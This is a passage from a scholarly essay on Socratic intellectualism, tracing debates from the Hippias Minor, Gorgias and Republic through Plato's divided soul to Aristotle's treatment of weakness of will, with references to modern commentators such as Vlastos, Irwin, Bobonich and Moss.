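Aristotle discusses the *Hippias Minor* in his *Metaphysics* (V.29) as an example of misleading reasoning. He says a false man is someone who readily deceives and enjoys it for its own sake, not anyone who is able to deceive. He also rejects the induction from limping feet to unjust souls. A man who limps on purpose is better than one who can't help it, but only because he is imitating a limp and his leg is sound. If he had made himself lame on purpose, by crippling himself for example, he would presumably be worse, and Aristotle thinks the same is true of character. A man who cheats his friends on purpose is not a just man imitating injustice.

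Weiss objects that Aristotle mixes up the dialogue's two arguments by making the first depend on a claim that appears only in the second. She also thinks his criticism is somewhat weaker once we see that Socrates is ranking people by ability. She is right about the mix-up, but Aristotle's point about limping is still sound, because it shows why a pattern that holds for runners and feet may fail for justice.

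Aristotle explains in Book 9 of the Metaphysics why a skill can be used in opposite ways. Heat can only make things hot, but medicine can produce either health or disease, because a doctor works from an account of what health is and knows from the same account what it is to lack health (IX.2). In IX.5 he adds that fire has to burn anything burnable it meets. Medicine can't work like that, because the doctor would have to heal and harm the same patient at once. Something else must decide which she does, and Aristotle says it is desire or choice.

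This fits the example of arithmetic exactly. Hippias' knowledge lets him either say 2,100 or avoid saying it, and which he does depends on what he wants. If justice were a capacity of this kind, a just woman and an expert cheat could know all the same things and differ only in their desires.

Aristotle therefore denies that justice is a capacity. In Book 5 of *The Nicomachean Ethics* (trans. H. Rackham, 1926), he says that the same capacity or science deals with opposites, but a settled state produces only one of them. Health, for example, makes people walk healthily and never makes them hobble. Justice is a settled state that makes people do just things and wish for what is just, so it includes a desire that a skill does not.

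In *Nicomachean Ethics* VI.5, Aristotle argues that practical wisdom is not a craft, because willing error is better than unwilling error in a craft but worse in practical wisdom, as it is in the virtues. A grammarian who misspells a word as a joke is no worse a grammarian, but a man who deliberately makes a mess of his life can't cite that as evidence that he could have lived wisely.

Aristotle is closer to Socrates than his criticism of the *Hippias Minor* suggests, since he too believes in a kind of understanding that nobody can misuse. Hannan finds him still drawn to the Socratic view in the *Eudemian Ethics* (VIII.1), where he argues that people can willingly misuse knowledge but not virtue or practical wisdom. Aristotle says Socrates was right to think that nothing is stronger than practical wisdom, and wrong only to call it knowledge.

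## From one's own good to justice

If nobody can misuse an understanding of justice, part of the reason must be what injustice does to the person who commits it. An expert in justice who wants only her own good will always act justly if and only if injustice always leaves her worse off. But Archelaus drowned a seven-year-old boy in a well and kept the throne of Macedon, and most people would say that the boy fared worse than Archelaus.

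### Two paradoxes

Socrates' claims about people's own good and about justice are easy to confuse, but Santas distinguished them in *The Socratic Paradoxes* (1964). As Cordeiro (2021) summarises him in *A Ética Socrática na Academia Anglo-Saxã*, the prudential paradox is that nobody desires bad things and that people who pursue them do so unwillingly. The moral paradox is that virtue is knowledge and that everyone who acts unjustly does so unwillingly. Plato also uses different words for the two claims. In the *Meno* and near the end of the *Protagoras*, Socrates denies that people willingly pursue things that are bad for them (*kaka*). In the *Gorgias* (509e), he denies that anyone willingly acts unjustly (*adikein*).

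According to *The "Prudential Paradox"* (Brickhouse and Smith 2010), the moral claim depends crucially on the prudential one. It also needs the benefit premise, that justice always benefits the just person. If injustice benefits the unjust person instead, the strength of knowledge will only make well-informed people act unjustly more reliably.

Santas therefore adds two doctrines to the prudential paradox, the benefit premise and the claim that people act unjustly only to get something they consider good for themselves. On his reading, the knowledge that makes someone virtuous has two independent parts: knowing which acts are just, and knowing that just acts are always better for oneself. Archelaus, like the brother who cheats over an inheritance, may have had the first part but not the second, so the argument depends mostly on the benefit premise.

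For the argument to work, the premise must be that every crime harms the criminal more than it benefits him. If even one crime were profitable overall, a person with perfect knowledge would commit it. If the murders injured Archelaus' soul only slightly, for example, ruling Macedon might still have been worth that injury.

### A ruined body and a ruined soul

In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates is in prison awaiting execution, and his friend Crito wants to help him escape and worries about what people will think. Socrates replies (47d–48a) that an athlete who listens to the crowd instead of his trainer or doctor will ruin his body, and that there is also something in us that just acts improve and unjust acts ruin. Crito agrees that life isn't worth living with a ruined body and that this other part of us is worth more than the body, so life can't be worth living when that part is ruined. Socrates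 doesn't name it here, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he calls it the soul in other dialogues.

The comparison shows how the harm of injustice could outweigh any gain, since money is of little use to a dying man, and how people could be badly off without noticing, as in the early stages of a disease. But it doesn't show that injustice *is* a disease. We know that certain diets ruin the body because people who follow them grow weak, which anyone can see whatever their views about diet. Socrates needs a comparable symptom of injustice, one that Archelaus himself would recognise as a misfortune. Crito doesn't ask for one because he already agrees with Socrates.

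### The refutation of Polus

In Plato's *Gorgias* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1925), Polus is much less obliging. He asks Socrates to picture a man who is caught plotting to become tyrant. His captors rack him, castrate him, burn out his eyes, make him watch as they torture his wife and children, and finally crucify him or burn him in pitch. Polus asks whether this man is happier than if he had seized power and lived as he liked. Socrates answers that neither man is happy, but the successful tyrant is more wretched. He insists that Polus, like everyone else, believes doing wrong is worse than suffering it.

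Socrates' claim that it is better to suffer evil than to do it would have surprised many Greeks. Vlastos, in *Happiness and Virtue in Socrates' Moral Theory* (1984), quotes the orator Isocrates, who praised earlier Athenians for preferring to do evil to others rather than suffer it. Isocrates thought every sensible man would choose the same, except a few who pretend to be wise.

Polus does admit, however, that doing wrong is more *aischron*, a word that means both shameful and ugly. Socrates builds his argument on this (474c–475e):

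1. Fine things, such as bodies, colours, sounds and laws, are fine because they are useful or because they give pleasure, as a beautiful body pleases those who look at it.
2. So shameful things are shameful because they are painful or bad.
3. So if one thing is more shameful than another, it is more painful, or worse, or both.
4. Doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it.
5. Doing wrong is not more painful than suffering it.
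6. Therefore doing wrong is worse than suffering it.

Polus concedes that, by this argument at least, nobody would choose to do wrong rather than suffer it.

*Did Vlastos Refute the Refutation of Polus?* (Pakaluk, 2005) sets out the objection Vlastos made to the argument in 1967. A beautiful body pleases the people looking at it, but by the fifth step Socrates is asking whether wrongdoing hurts the people *doing* it. To be consistent, he should have asked whether doing wrong or suffering it is more painful to see or think about. Polus could then have answered that most people are more upset by a villain who prospers than by an innocent person who suffers, because "resentment is more easily aroused than pity". Doing wrong would then be more shameful because it pains onlookers more, which would not show whether it is bad for the wrongdoer.

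The word "bad" raises the same difficulty. Laws are useful to a whole city, so perhaps shameful acts are bad for a whole city too. D. Levy, commenting on Pakaluk's *Was Polus Refuted?* (2005), asks how we know that we don't condemn an act merely because it pains us to see it or harms the community. In that sense, murder could be worse than being murdered without harming the murderer.

Another reader of the same post tries to save the argument by taking "painful" throughout to mean painful for the doer or sufferer. But then Polus has no reason to accept the second step, since he agreed to it after thinking about what is pleasant to behold. According to Roberts, in *Callicles' Critique & the Argumentative Structure of Plato's Gorgias*, scholars have rushed to defend the argument as valid, and Pakaluk also thinks Vlastos can be answered. Vlastos still seems to have the better case, because Socrates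 himself brought in the beholder.

Even if the argument were valid, it would prove too little. Pakaluk points out that it compares doing and suffering the same kind of wrong, so it doesn't show that telling a slight lie is worse than being murdered. Archelaus's alternative to drowning the boy was to leave him alone and give up the throne, not to be drowned by him. Socrates has to show that this alternative would have been better for Archelaus.

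Socrates tries to do so a little later (477a–e). Poverty, disease and injustice are the bad conditions of property, body and soul respectively, and Polus agrees that injustice is the most shameful. Since it is not the most painful, Socrates infers that it must be the most harmful and therefore the greatest evil, which would outweigh the benefit of any throne. But the inference relies on the same test of what is shameful, so it has the same weakness.

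If injustice is a disease of the soul, then judges are the soul's doctors, and Archelaus is like a patient who avoids surgery out of a childish fear of pain. Socrates concludes that wrongdoers should hurry to court and accuse themselves. He adds that the way to hurt an enemy who has stolen gold is to make sure he keeps it and, if possible, never dies. Callicles asks whether Socrates is joking, because if he is serious, human life must be upside down.

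### Callicles and Thrasymachus

Callicles thinks that Polus went wrong by granting, out of shame, that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it. He says this is true only by convention. By nature, whatever is worse is more shameful, and being wronged is worse, fit only for a slave who would be better off dead. In his view, the weak majority make the laws. They frighten stronger people by calling it unjust to want more than others have, and they are happy with equal shares because they are inferior. Callicles thinks animals and wars show that it is just by nature for the stronger to have more. Xerxes had no right to invade Greece except his strength, and Heracles drove off Geryon's cattle without paying for them. Callicles says that people catch the best young men early, like lion cubs, and tame them with talk of equality, but that a man who is strong enough will trample on all this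 and become their master.

Callicles also says what such a man stands to gain. In a passage that Roberts quotes, he recommends letting one's appetites grow as large as possible and having the courage and intelligence to satisfy them. He says most people can't do this, so they hide their weakness by praising self-control and justice.

Thrasymachus, the sophist in the first book of the *Republic*, talks more about money than about nature. He says justice is whatever benefits the stronger, meaning those who rule, so everyone else who acts justly serves somebody else's good. He argues that a just man gets less out of a partnership than an unjust one and pays more tax on the same property. In public office, the just man neglects his own affairs and annoys his friends by refusing them favours. Thrasymachus adds that people despise petty thieves, but that even the victims of a man who enslaves a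 whole city call him happy.

Both men could accept prudential intellectualism. They could agree that people want their own good and that knowledge is stronger than passion, and conclude that anyone who knows what is good for him will take whatever he can get.

Roberts explains that Callicles' objection is serious because the argument against Polus, strictly speaking, shows only that his beliefs conflict. Polus could resolve the conflict by giving up any one of them, and Callicles gives up the claim that doing wrong is by nature more shameful than suffering it. Socrates answers that the majority are stronger than any one man and consider doing wrong more shameful, so by Callicles' own standard it is more shameful by nature too. Callicles replies that by "stronger" he never meant a rabble of slaves.

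For many pages after that, Socrates argues against the life of unlimited appetite and hardly mentions doing and suffering wrong. Roberts takes this as an indirect answer. Callicles thinks it good to take more than one's share because he thinks it good to satisfy enormous appetites, so if that life is miserable, his objection loses its support. This reading explains the dialogue's structure well, but it doesn't establish the benefit premise, because a person could have a bad reason for admiring injustice even if injustice were harmless. Socrates adds that self-controlled people treat others appropriately and are therefore just (507a–b). But a usurper might have excellent control of his appetites and still commit murder when he needs to.

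### What a soul is for

Socrates' last argument against Thrasymachus uses no premise about shame (352d–354a). He says a thing's function is what only it can do, or what it does better than anything else. Only eyes can see, and although a dagger can cut vine shoots, a pruning knife cuts them best. Anything with a function has a virtue that enables it to perform that function well. The soul's functions are managing, ruling, deliberating and living, so a good soul lives well and a bad soul lives badly. Socrates and Thrasymachus have already agreed that justice is the virtue of the soul, so the just man lives well, and whoever lives well is happy. Since being happy benefits a person and being wretched does not, injustice is never more beneficial than justice.

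Here "living well" has to mean both performing an activity well and having a life that is good for oneself. But something can perform well without benefiting itself, as a pruning knife's sharpness benefits the gardener and not the knife. Thrasymachus could grant that just people are very good at living in a community, and add that this is why their neighbours benefit from them. He had also begun by classing injustice with virtue and wisdom, and gave way only after an argument that few readers find convincing. Socrates himself ends the book dissatisfied, saying that as long as he doesn't know what justice is, he can hardly know whether it is a virtue or whether the just man is happy.

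### Means, part or whole

How to prove the benefit premise depends on how virtue contributes to happiness. Terence Irwin reads Socrates as treating virtue as a means, a craft that produces happiness as medicine produces health. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this suits the comparison with crafts, because people generally value crafts for their results. But this reading also makes the benefit premise a claim about results, and injustice seems to have brought Archelaus excellent ones.

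Vlastos thinks that Socrates values virtue for itself as well. To show how someone can want a thing both for itself and for happiness, he gives the example of the slow movement of a Beethoven symphony, which he plays both for its own sake and as part of the symphony. He asks whether virtue is the whole of happiness for Socrates or only the most important part. Some of Socrates' remarks suggest that it is the whole. He tells Crito that living well is the same as living justly, and he tells the jury that no evil can happen to a good man.

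Vlastos doubts that Socrates literally identifies happiness with virtue. Suppose a traveller has to choose between two beds, one freshly made and the other soaked in a drunkard's vomit. Neither bed would affect his virtue, so if happiness were nothing but virtue, he would have no reason to prefer the clean one. Most everyday choices likewise leave virtue unaffected. Socrates himself counts health and wealth as goods in the *Gorgias*, and he tells Polus that he would wish neither to do wrong nor to suffer it. He would have no reason to mind suffering wrong if it did not reduce his happiness.

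Vlastos attributes to Socrates the view that virtue is enough for happiness and that other goods, used virtuously, add a little more. Job, for example, would be slightly happier if he got his camels back, and more so if he regained his health. On this reading, when Socrates says that his accusers can't harm him, he means that any harm would be negligible, just as someone who agrees to post a friend's letter might say it is no trouble at all.

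Irwin, reviewing Vlastos's *Socrates, Ironist and Moral Philosopher* in the London Review of Books, replied that a part can't be enough for the whole. Someone who has heard only the slow movement of a symphony, however good it is, has not heard the symphony. Vlastos could answer that happiness, unlike hearing a symphony, comes in degrees, and that virtue alone secures enough of it for deep and lasting contentment. This is coherent, but Socrates would still have to explain why no amount of other goods could make up for the loss of virtue.

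That problem disappears if virtue is the whole of happiness, since an unjust person then gives up the only thing worth having. But Callicles would say that this isn't the happiness he wants. In the *Meno*, Meno could easily agree that everyone wants to be happy, because he had things like health and gold in mind. As Socrates ties happiness more closely to virtue, it becomes less obvious that everyone wants to be happy in that sense.

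### How injustice damages a soul

The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes three scholarly accounts of what goes wrong in an unjust soul. Penner, Rowe and Reshotko hold that only ignorance and false judgement can injure a soul. Penner thinks this injury matters because the soul is the instrument by which a person lives. But his account risks being circular. If the murders harmed Archelaus only by strengthening his belief that crime benefits the criminal, something else must make that belief false. Penner could reply that a man who is wrong about this will make other bad choices too, but he would have to show that Archelaus did.

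Lloyd Gerson, Weiss and Paul Woodruff think that injustice breaks up the unity of the soul. Socrates tells Callicles that he would rather have his lyre out of tune, or most people against him, than be out of tune with himself. In the first book of the *Republic*, he argues that even a gang of thieves can achieve nothing if its members wrong one another. Injustice within one person, he says, likewise sets him against himself. Plato later explains this by dividing the soul into parts. The thieves are an awkward example, because a gang whose members deal fairly with one another can rob everyone else effectively. A man might similarly be at peace with himself and still treat others unjustly.

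Brickhouse and Smith combine the two answers. Cordeiro reports that they think wrongdoing strengthens the unruly appetites that cloud a person's judgement of what is good for him. This best explains how *doing* wrong could damage someone, rather than merely show that he was already damaged. But it fits a glutton or a lecher better than a magistrate who sells one verdict without much excitement and invests the money sensibly.

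### Whether Socrates is an egoist

All three accounts look for the harm in Archelaus, although the obvious victim is the boy. Vlastos notes that happiness in these discussions always means the agent's own, and that Plato never argues for this assumption. In Cordeiro's account, Penner calls Socrates a psychological egoist, who thinks that people in fact seek their own good, but not an ethical egoist, who thinks that they have a moral duty to. His advice takes the form "if you want to be happy, be just", much as a recipe gives instructions for anyone who wants a cake. On this view, Socrates objects to harming others because it isn't in one's own interest.

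Sara Ahbel-Rappe denies that Socrates is an egoist, and the *Apology* contains evidence for her view. Socrates tells the jury that he has neglected his own affairs for years to urge each of them, like a father or elder brother, to care about virtue. He says he is defending himself more for their sake than his own, to keep them from mistreating a gift from the god. Even in the *Gorgias*, he wants people to take guilty friends and relatives to court so that the wrongdoers' souls will recover.

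None of this refutes Penner, because helping others may be part of what Socrates considers good for himself. Nor is he selfish if he values justice for its own sake as part of his happiness. But giving up egoism altogether would not make the argument from knowledge to virtue succeed. If people also cared about others for those others' sake, Socrates would have less need to prove that justice benefits the just person. He would instead have to show that everyone cares about others in this way, which apparently wasn't true of Archelaus.

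### The kind of soul an agent has

A doctor who knows what is healthy for people doesn't yet know what is healthy for fish, since seawater keeps fish alive but poisons people. What is healthy for a soul likewise depends on the kind of soul it is. Brickhouse and Smith's account applies to a soul whose appetites grow when it indulges them, and the unity account applies to a soul that can be in conflict with itself. The function argument depends on the function of the soul in question. Penner's Socrates thinks that there is one happiness for everyone and a single science of how to reach it, but by "everyone" he means human beings.

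Socrates could fairly answer Callicles' appeal to the animals by saying that people differ from lions, which do themselves no harm by taking the largest share of a carcass. But if a lion can thrive on what would ruin a person, then even a proof that injustice damages every human soul would not settle whether it damages an agent with a different constitution. Such an agent could want its own good, know exactly what that was, and always act on this knowledge, and still have no reason to be just.

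## Plato's divided soul and whether it gives up the Socratic view

What injustice does to a soul depends on what the soul is like, and in the early dialogues Socrates says little about that. In Book IV of the *Republic* he argues that the soul has three parts. He had told Protagoras that pleasure and fear can't drag knowledge about like a slave, but he now describes people whose desires force them to act against their own reasoning. Many scholars conclude that by this point Plato had given up Socratic intellectualism.

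Socrates approaches the parts of the soul through his account of an ideal city with three classes (moneymakers, soldiers and rulers), which is just because each class does only its own work. He expects a just person to resemble a just city. People associate spirit with the Thracians, love of learning with the Athenians and love of money with the Phoenicians, and he thinks a people can get such a trait only from its members. He finds it hard to settle whether we learn, get angry and want food with three different parts of the soul or with the whole soul each time (435e–436b).

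### The thirsty man who won't drink

Socrates' argument starts from the principle that nothing can do or undergo opposites at the same time, in the same part of itself and in relation to the same thing. He considers two apparent exceptions. A man who stands still while waving his arms isn't both at rest and in motion, because one part of him is at rest and another part is moving. A top that spins on the spot is at rest with respect to its upright axis but in motion with respect to its circumference. Socrates adopts the principle as a hypothesis, without claiming to have proved it, and agrees that if it turns out to be false, he must give up everything he has concluded from it.

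He then argues as follows (437b–439d):

1. Wanting a thing and rejecting it are opposites, like pulling something towards you and pushing it away.
2. People are often thirsty and at the same time unwilling to drink.
3. Nothing can do opposites in the same part of itself, at the same time and in relation to the same thing.
4. So these people want the drink with one part of the soul and refuse it with another.

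Socrates compares a thirsty person who refuses to drink to an archer, who pushes the bow with one hand and pulls it with the other. He says the refusal comes from calculation, as when a patient remembers that his doctor has forbidden him water. He gives the name "reason" to the part of the soul that calculates, and "appetite" to the part that feels hunger, thirst and lust.

Singpurwalla points out in *The Tripartite Theory of Motivation in Plato's Republic* that the man wants and refuses the same drink, which is more than the familiar fact that we can't have everything we want. He has an impulse and an opinion about whether to act on it. But a defender of the *Protagoras* could say that he wants the drink for the relief and refuses it for his health, and that an undivided soul could weigh one against the other. To block this reply, Socrates has to show that thirst isn't already a judgement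 about what is good.

### Thirst for drink, not for good drink

He tries to do so in the middle of the argument, when he warns Plato's brother Glaucon not to let anyone upset them by objecting that everybody desires *good* drink and not just drink, because everybody desires good things (438a). This imaginary objector sounds a lot like Socrates in the *Meno*, and Glaucon admits that he may have a point.

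Socrates answers by discussing correlatives, which are terms that come in pairs. The greater is greater than the less, and the much greater is greater than the much less. Knowledge in general is of whatever people can know, while architecture, a particular kind of knowledge, is of building houses. We must qualify both members of a pair or neither. So thirst, simply as thirst, is for drink, not for hot or cold drink, much or little, good or bad. A thirsty person who is also hot will want a cold drink, but he wants it cold because he is hot.

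Terence Irwin and John Cooper think Plato rejects the desire premise here. On their reading, appetites are good-independent, which Singpurwalla describes as neither arising from our thoughts about what is good nor responding to them. A traveller who learns that a well is poisoned won't drink from it, but he will still be thirsty. On the *Meno*'s account, by contrast, the woman with the quiche should stop wanting it once she finds out about the mushrooms.

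Barney thinks Socrates is making a point about the logic of correlatives, not about psychology. Since Socrates accepts that actual thirsts are often for something cold, he could also accept that they are always for something the thirsty person thinks good. Barney also suggests that thirst may take drink *as* its good, much as a city can take wealth as its good.

Barney is right that the lesson about correlatives doesn't refute the *Meno*. But the argument about the thirsty man depends on his thirst persisting while he judges by reason that drinking is bad for him. Otherwise he would have no conflict, and Socrates would have no grounds for dividing the man's soul. So whether or not his thirst includes some crude idea that the drink is good, correcting his considered opinion doesn't get rid of it. This is a problem for the Socratic hope that teaching people what is good will change what they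 want.

### Leontius and the corpses

Socrates still has to find a third part of the soul, so he tells a story about Leontius, who was walking up to Athens from Piraeus when he saw corpses near the public executioner. Leontius wanted to look at them but was also disgusted and turned away. For a while he struggled with himself and covered his face. Then the desire overpowered him, and he opened his eyes wide, ran up to the bodies and told his eyes to "take your fill of the fine spectacle!"

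Leontius was angry with his own desire, so Socrates concludes that anger is not an appetite. He calls the part that gets angry spirit (*thumos*), and says that it normally sides with reason, as a dog obeys a shepherd. But spirit is not reason, because small children and animals have plenty of spirit and no reason, and because the two can conflict, as when Homer's Odysseus is furious at his disloyal maids but has to restrain himself until the right moment for revenge. As Singpurwalla describes the finished theory, spirit aims at victory and honour, while appetite aims at food, drink, sex, the money that buys them, and anything else that looks attractive. Reason aims at truth and at what is best for the whole person, so it has its own goals and does more than work out how to get what the other parts want.

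*Choosing and Desire in Plato's Republic* denies that akrasia plays any part in the argument for dividing the soul. The thirsty man supports this view, because his conflict is enough to show that his soul has two parts even though he doesn't drink. But Leontius does give in, and if he still judges that he shouldn't look at the corpses while he is looking at them, the *Republic* allows clear-eyed akrasia.

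Gabriela Carone thinks that Plato's divided soul doesn't give up the Socratic view. On her view, strong desires make people change their minds, so at the moment Leontius looks, he thinks it best to look. Bobonich, in *Agency in Plato's Republic*, argues that Leontius never changes his mind. Leontius struggles for some time, so he isn't acting before he has thought. He also calls his eyes wretched, using the opposite of the Greek word for "happy", and Bobonich thinks that only reason makes judgements about happiness. Bobonich's most interesting argument is that if Leontius' reason had come to favour looking while his spirit still objected, reason and spirit would already have disagreed, and Socrates wouldn't then have needed the examples of Odysseus or the children to show that they are different.

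The word "wretched" is weak evidence, since people also curse themselves for things they have just talked themselves into. The argument about Odysseus is better, although it assumes that Plato would have noticed the shortcut. Bobonich admits that Plato never says outright what Leontius' reason was doing. But Socrates then says that desires often force a man to act against his calculation and that the man reproaches himself afterwards, which would be an odd way to describe someone whose calculation had changed. Plato describes a similar conflict in the *Phaedrus*, where he compares the soul to a charioteer with two horses, and the black horse drags the others towards a beautiful boy against their will. Bobonich's reading therefore seems more natural.

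Even so, Leontius probably has only a belief that he shouldn't look, while the strength premise is about knowledge. In the *Republic*, the people with knowledge are philosophers, and Socrates says that when someone's desires run strongly in one direction they grow weaker in others, like a stream diverted into another channel (485d). Some scholars use this image to argue that the *Republic* rules out akrasia. Bobonich replies that the strongest desire on a given occasion seems to determine what a person does, and that for many people this could be an appetite. A philosopher whose desires all run towards learning might still be safe from akrasia, but her weak appetites would protect her, rather than any power of knowledge itself.

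### Training before understanding

Argument alone doesn't weaken people's appetites. In Book IV, Plato has Socrates compare the education of the city's soldiers to dyeing wool (429d–430b). Dyers who want a lasting purple choose white wool and prepare it carefully before dipping it, because otherwise the colour washes out. Musical and physical training similarly prepares the soldiers to absorb the laws' teaching about what to fear, so that pleasure, pain, fear and desire can't wash it out. Socrates calls the power to hold on to this teaching courage.

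In the *Protagoras*, courage is knowledge of what is dreadful and what is not, but the soldiers in the *Republic* have only a correct and lasting *belief* about this. Socrates calls this the courage of a citizen, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in the *Republic* ordinary virtues of this kind rank below those that depend on wisdom. The future rulers begin with the same training as the soldiers. Socrates wants children to grow up with good music and poetry so that they hate what is shameful before they are old enough to understand why (401d–402a).

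In the *Republic*, Socrates also takes self-mastery more literally than before. He first finds the phrase "master of himself" absurd, because anyone who is master of himself must also be his own slave, but he decides it means that the better part of a person rules the worse part. In the *Protagoras* he had said that giving in to oneself was simply ignorance.

Rachana Kamtekar, in an interview with Fitch, recalls the account she learned as a student. On this account, Socrates naively thought that people always do what they believe is best for them. Plato was cleverer and realised that appetite and anger can make people act against what they know, so he thought virtue was knowledge together with appetite and anger that are in harmony with it. Kamtekar now thinks this account is wrong, partly because Plato continues to say, after dividing the soul, that nobody does wrong willingly.

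### Unwilling wrongdoing in the later dialogues

The best evidence for her view is in Book VI of the *Republic*, where Socrates says that every soul pursues the good and does everything for its sake, although it only dimly senses what the good is and can't grasp it firmly (505d–e). If appetites don't aim at the good, it is hard to see how Leontius was acting for its sake when his appetite drove him to run up to the corpses.

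Defenders of good-independent appetites can answer that the Greek for "does everything" is also an idiom for going to any lengths. On that reading, Socrates means only that people care a great deal about the good. *Desires and Values* suggests another way to reconcile the two passages, in which the parts of the soul produce desires for particular objects, and values add an image of the good that makes these desires acceptable motives for the whole person. This works well for a miser who has persuaded himself that saving is a virtue, but badly for Leontius, who doesn't find his motive acceptable even while he acts on it.

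In Plato's *Timaeus* (trans. R. G. Bury, 1929), the main speaker calls folly a disease of the soul that takes two forms, madness and ignorance (86b–87b). He considers extreme pleasures and pains the worst of the soul's diseases, because someone experiencing them can't see, hear or reason properly. One of his examples is a man with too much seed in his marrow, which the speaker blames on porous bones. The man spends most of his life crazed by sexual desire, and people call him wicked when he is really ill. "No one is voluntarily wicked", the speaker says. He argues that people become wicked through a bad bodily condition and a bad upbringing, so parents deserve more blame than children, although everyone must still try to escape from vice.

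This repeats the Socratic conclusion but gives a different reason for it. In the *Gorgias*, Archelaus acts unwillingly because he is mistaken about what benefits him, whereas the man with porous bones does so because he didn't choose his bones. The second man's pleasures do their damage partly by spoiling his judgement, which is a Socratic thought. But someone could accept that nobody chooses the causes of his own vice and still think that vicious people often know better.

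The *Laws* is similar. Its main speaker, an unnamed Athenian, holds that all bad people are unwillingly bad, and so that everyone who acts unjustly does so unwillingly (860d). This creates a problem for the criminal code he is drafting. As Weiss explains in *Two Related Contradictions in Laws IX*, the Athenian also thinks it right to punish voluntary injustices more severely than involuntary ones, which implies that some injustices are voluntary. The Athenian responds by distinguishing injury from injustice. People can injure others voluntarily or involuntarily, and the law should make them pay for the damage either way. Injustice is a diseased condition of the soul, and the law should cure it by whatever makes people hate injustice, whether conversation, honours, fines or pain.

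Socrates said at his trial that unwilling wrongdoers need teaching, whereas the Athenian also prescribes pleasures and pains. He then defines injustice as the tyranny of anger, fear, pleasure and desire in the soul (863e), and treats ignorance as a separate cause of wrongdoing. So both late dialogues keep the claim that wrongdoing is unwilling, but neither clearly keeps the claim that it always comes from ignorance. They are weaker evidence for the desire premise than *Republic* 505d–e.

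### Whether appetite has a view of the good

Kamtekar argues that each part of the soul has its own version of the good. Appetite seeks it as what is pleasant, spirit as what is fine, and reason as what is best all things considered. Each part therefore responds to a real aspect of the good, even when following that part makes a person's life worse. She also denies that Plato had an earlier theory to abandon. The *Protagoras* is the only dialogue in which Socrates says that people always do what they believe is best, and she thinks he is working out there what would have to be true for Protagoras to be able to teach virtue. Elsewhere he says only that we desire and pursue our own good.

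Jessica Moss, in *Appearances and Calculations* (2008), explains appetite through optical illusions. In Book X, Socrates says that a straight stick looks bent in water even to someone who has measured it. He uses the principle of opposites again to infer that the part of us that believes the measurement is not the part that accepts the appearance. Moss argues that this is the same division as in Book IV. Appetite takes pleasant things to be good because they look good, and it cannot do the calculation that would correct the mistake. The "power of appearance" from the *Protagoras* remains, but it can now permanently mislead one part of a person while another part knows the truth.

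Singpurwalla's view is similar. In another essay, she argues that the parts of the soul are fundamentally different ways of taking in the world, and that the different desires result from these. Her evidence that appetites involve ideas about value comes mainly from Book VIII, where Socrates describes how people degenerate. A young man who lacks knowledge comes to be ruled by his appetites, which fill him with false beliefs about what is worth having (560b–c). A miserly man holds his worse appetites down by force and fear instead of persuading them that it would be worse to indulge them (554c–d). She takes this to suggest that appetites can be persuaded. Wilburn (2014), in *Is Appetite Ever "Persuaded"?*, denies that the second passage shows this and thinks that, for Plato, appetite cannot be persuaded.

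Bobonich adds that appetite must be able to plan. His evidence is that Socrates calls it money-loving because money is the easiest way to satisfy its desires. Hendrik Lorenz denies that appetite can connect means with ends at all, since Socrates also calls it unreasoning. But Bobonich points out that ex-smokers know what it is like to make an elaborate plan to get cigarettes and feel drawn to take the first step, while judging that they shouldn't smoke. If the judgement belongs to reason, the plan presumably belongs to appetite.

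All these readings fit *Republic* 505d–e better than the reading Irwin and Cooper share, and Moss's best explains why an appetite can persist after a belief is corrected. But they preserve less of the Socratic argument than one might expect. In the *Meno*, a person has one opinion about what is good, and her desires follow it. If appetite has an opinion of its own that reason can't change, then a person can know what is good for her while part of her still disagrees, and the desire premise no longer guarantees that her knowledge will determine what she does. The Stoics later saved the older view by denying that the soul contains any source of motivation separate from reason.

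### The clever rogue

Socrates returns to the power of knowledge in Book VII of Plato's *Republic*, which opens with prisoners who have been chained in a cave since childhood and take the shadows on its wall for real things. One of them gets free, climbs out into the daylight and eventually looks at the sun. The sun stands for the Form of the Good, which Socrates considers the most important thing anyone can learn. He holds that just acts and everything else are beneficial only through their relation to it, and that nobody can act wisely without having seen it.

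He then criticises teachers who claim to put knowledge into a soul, like sight into blind eyes (518b–519b). In his view, the soul can already see but is looking the wrong way. Like an eye that could turn from darkness to light only with the whole body, the soul's power of knowing can face the good only if the whole soul turns. He compares the other so-called virtues to those of the body, because people acquire them by habit and practice. Intelligence, he says, is more divine and never loses its power, but it is useful or harmful depending on which way it faces.

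Socrates asks Glaucon whether he has noticed how keenly people who are bad but clever see whatever interests them. They use their sharp sight for bad ends, so the better they see, the more harm they do. Gluttony and similar pleasures have attached leaden weights to their souls, which pull their gaze downwards. If someone had removed these weights in childhood, they would see the truth as sharply as they see the things they now pursue.

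Intelligence of this kind clearly doesn't bring good ends with it. Making the rogue cleverer only makes him more dangerous, just as money helps the foolish rich man in the *Euthydemus* do more damage. But the rogue has never seen the Form of the Good. Socrates gives no example of a man who has seen it and then uses what he knows to rob people, and if the whole soul has to turn before anyone can see it, no such man can exist. Knowledge and virtue therefore remain linked, but partly because people with bad ends can't gain the knowledge.

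This is a large claim to rest on a metaphor. If every soul pursues the good, a clever rogue has a motive to find out whether what he pursues is good. Socrates would say that the rogue never asks, because the weights keep him looking at food and money. That is believable of a glutton but less so of a calm, curious villain with modest tastes, and Socrates doesn't explain what would keep such a man from the truth.

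How far intelligence can be separated from good ends depends on how one interprets Plato's account of appetite. If 505d–e holds for every part of the soul, the rogue wants the good like everyone else but pursues the wrong things because he doesn't know what the good is. If appetites don't aim at the good at all, an intelligent man can spend his life serving them.

Philosophers who have seen the Form of the Good present a different difficulty. They would rather stay outside the cave, and the city's founders have to compel them to go back down and take their turn at ruling. Socrates says they will agree, because they are just and the demand is just (520d–e). If ruling is better for them than philosophy, it is strange that anyone has to compel them. If it is worse, they knowingly choose what is worse for themselves because it is just, which prudential intellectualism says nobody does.

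## Aristotle's reply on weakness of will

Leontius looked at the corpses although he thought he shouldn't, and Plato doesn't say what happened to that thought while he was looking. Aristotle takes up this question in Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. In chapter 2 he objects that Socrates' denial of akrasia, or weakness of will, contradicts the observed facts, but he points only to the fact that *before* passion takes hold, an akratic person doesn't think he should act as he later does. Socrates could accept that and say that the person changes his mind when the temptation arrives. Aristotle leaves open the possibility that the akratic person acts in ignorance, and asks what kind of ignorance it would be.

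### People who already agree that they shouldn't

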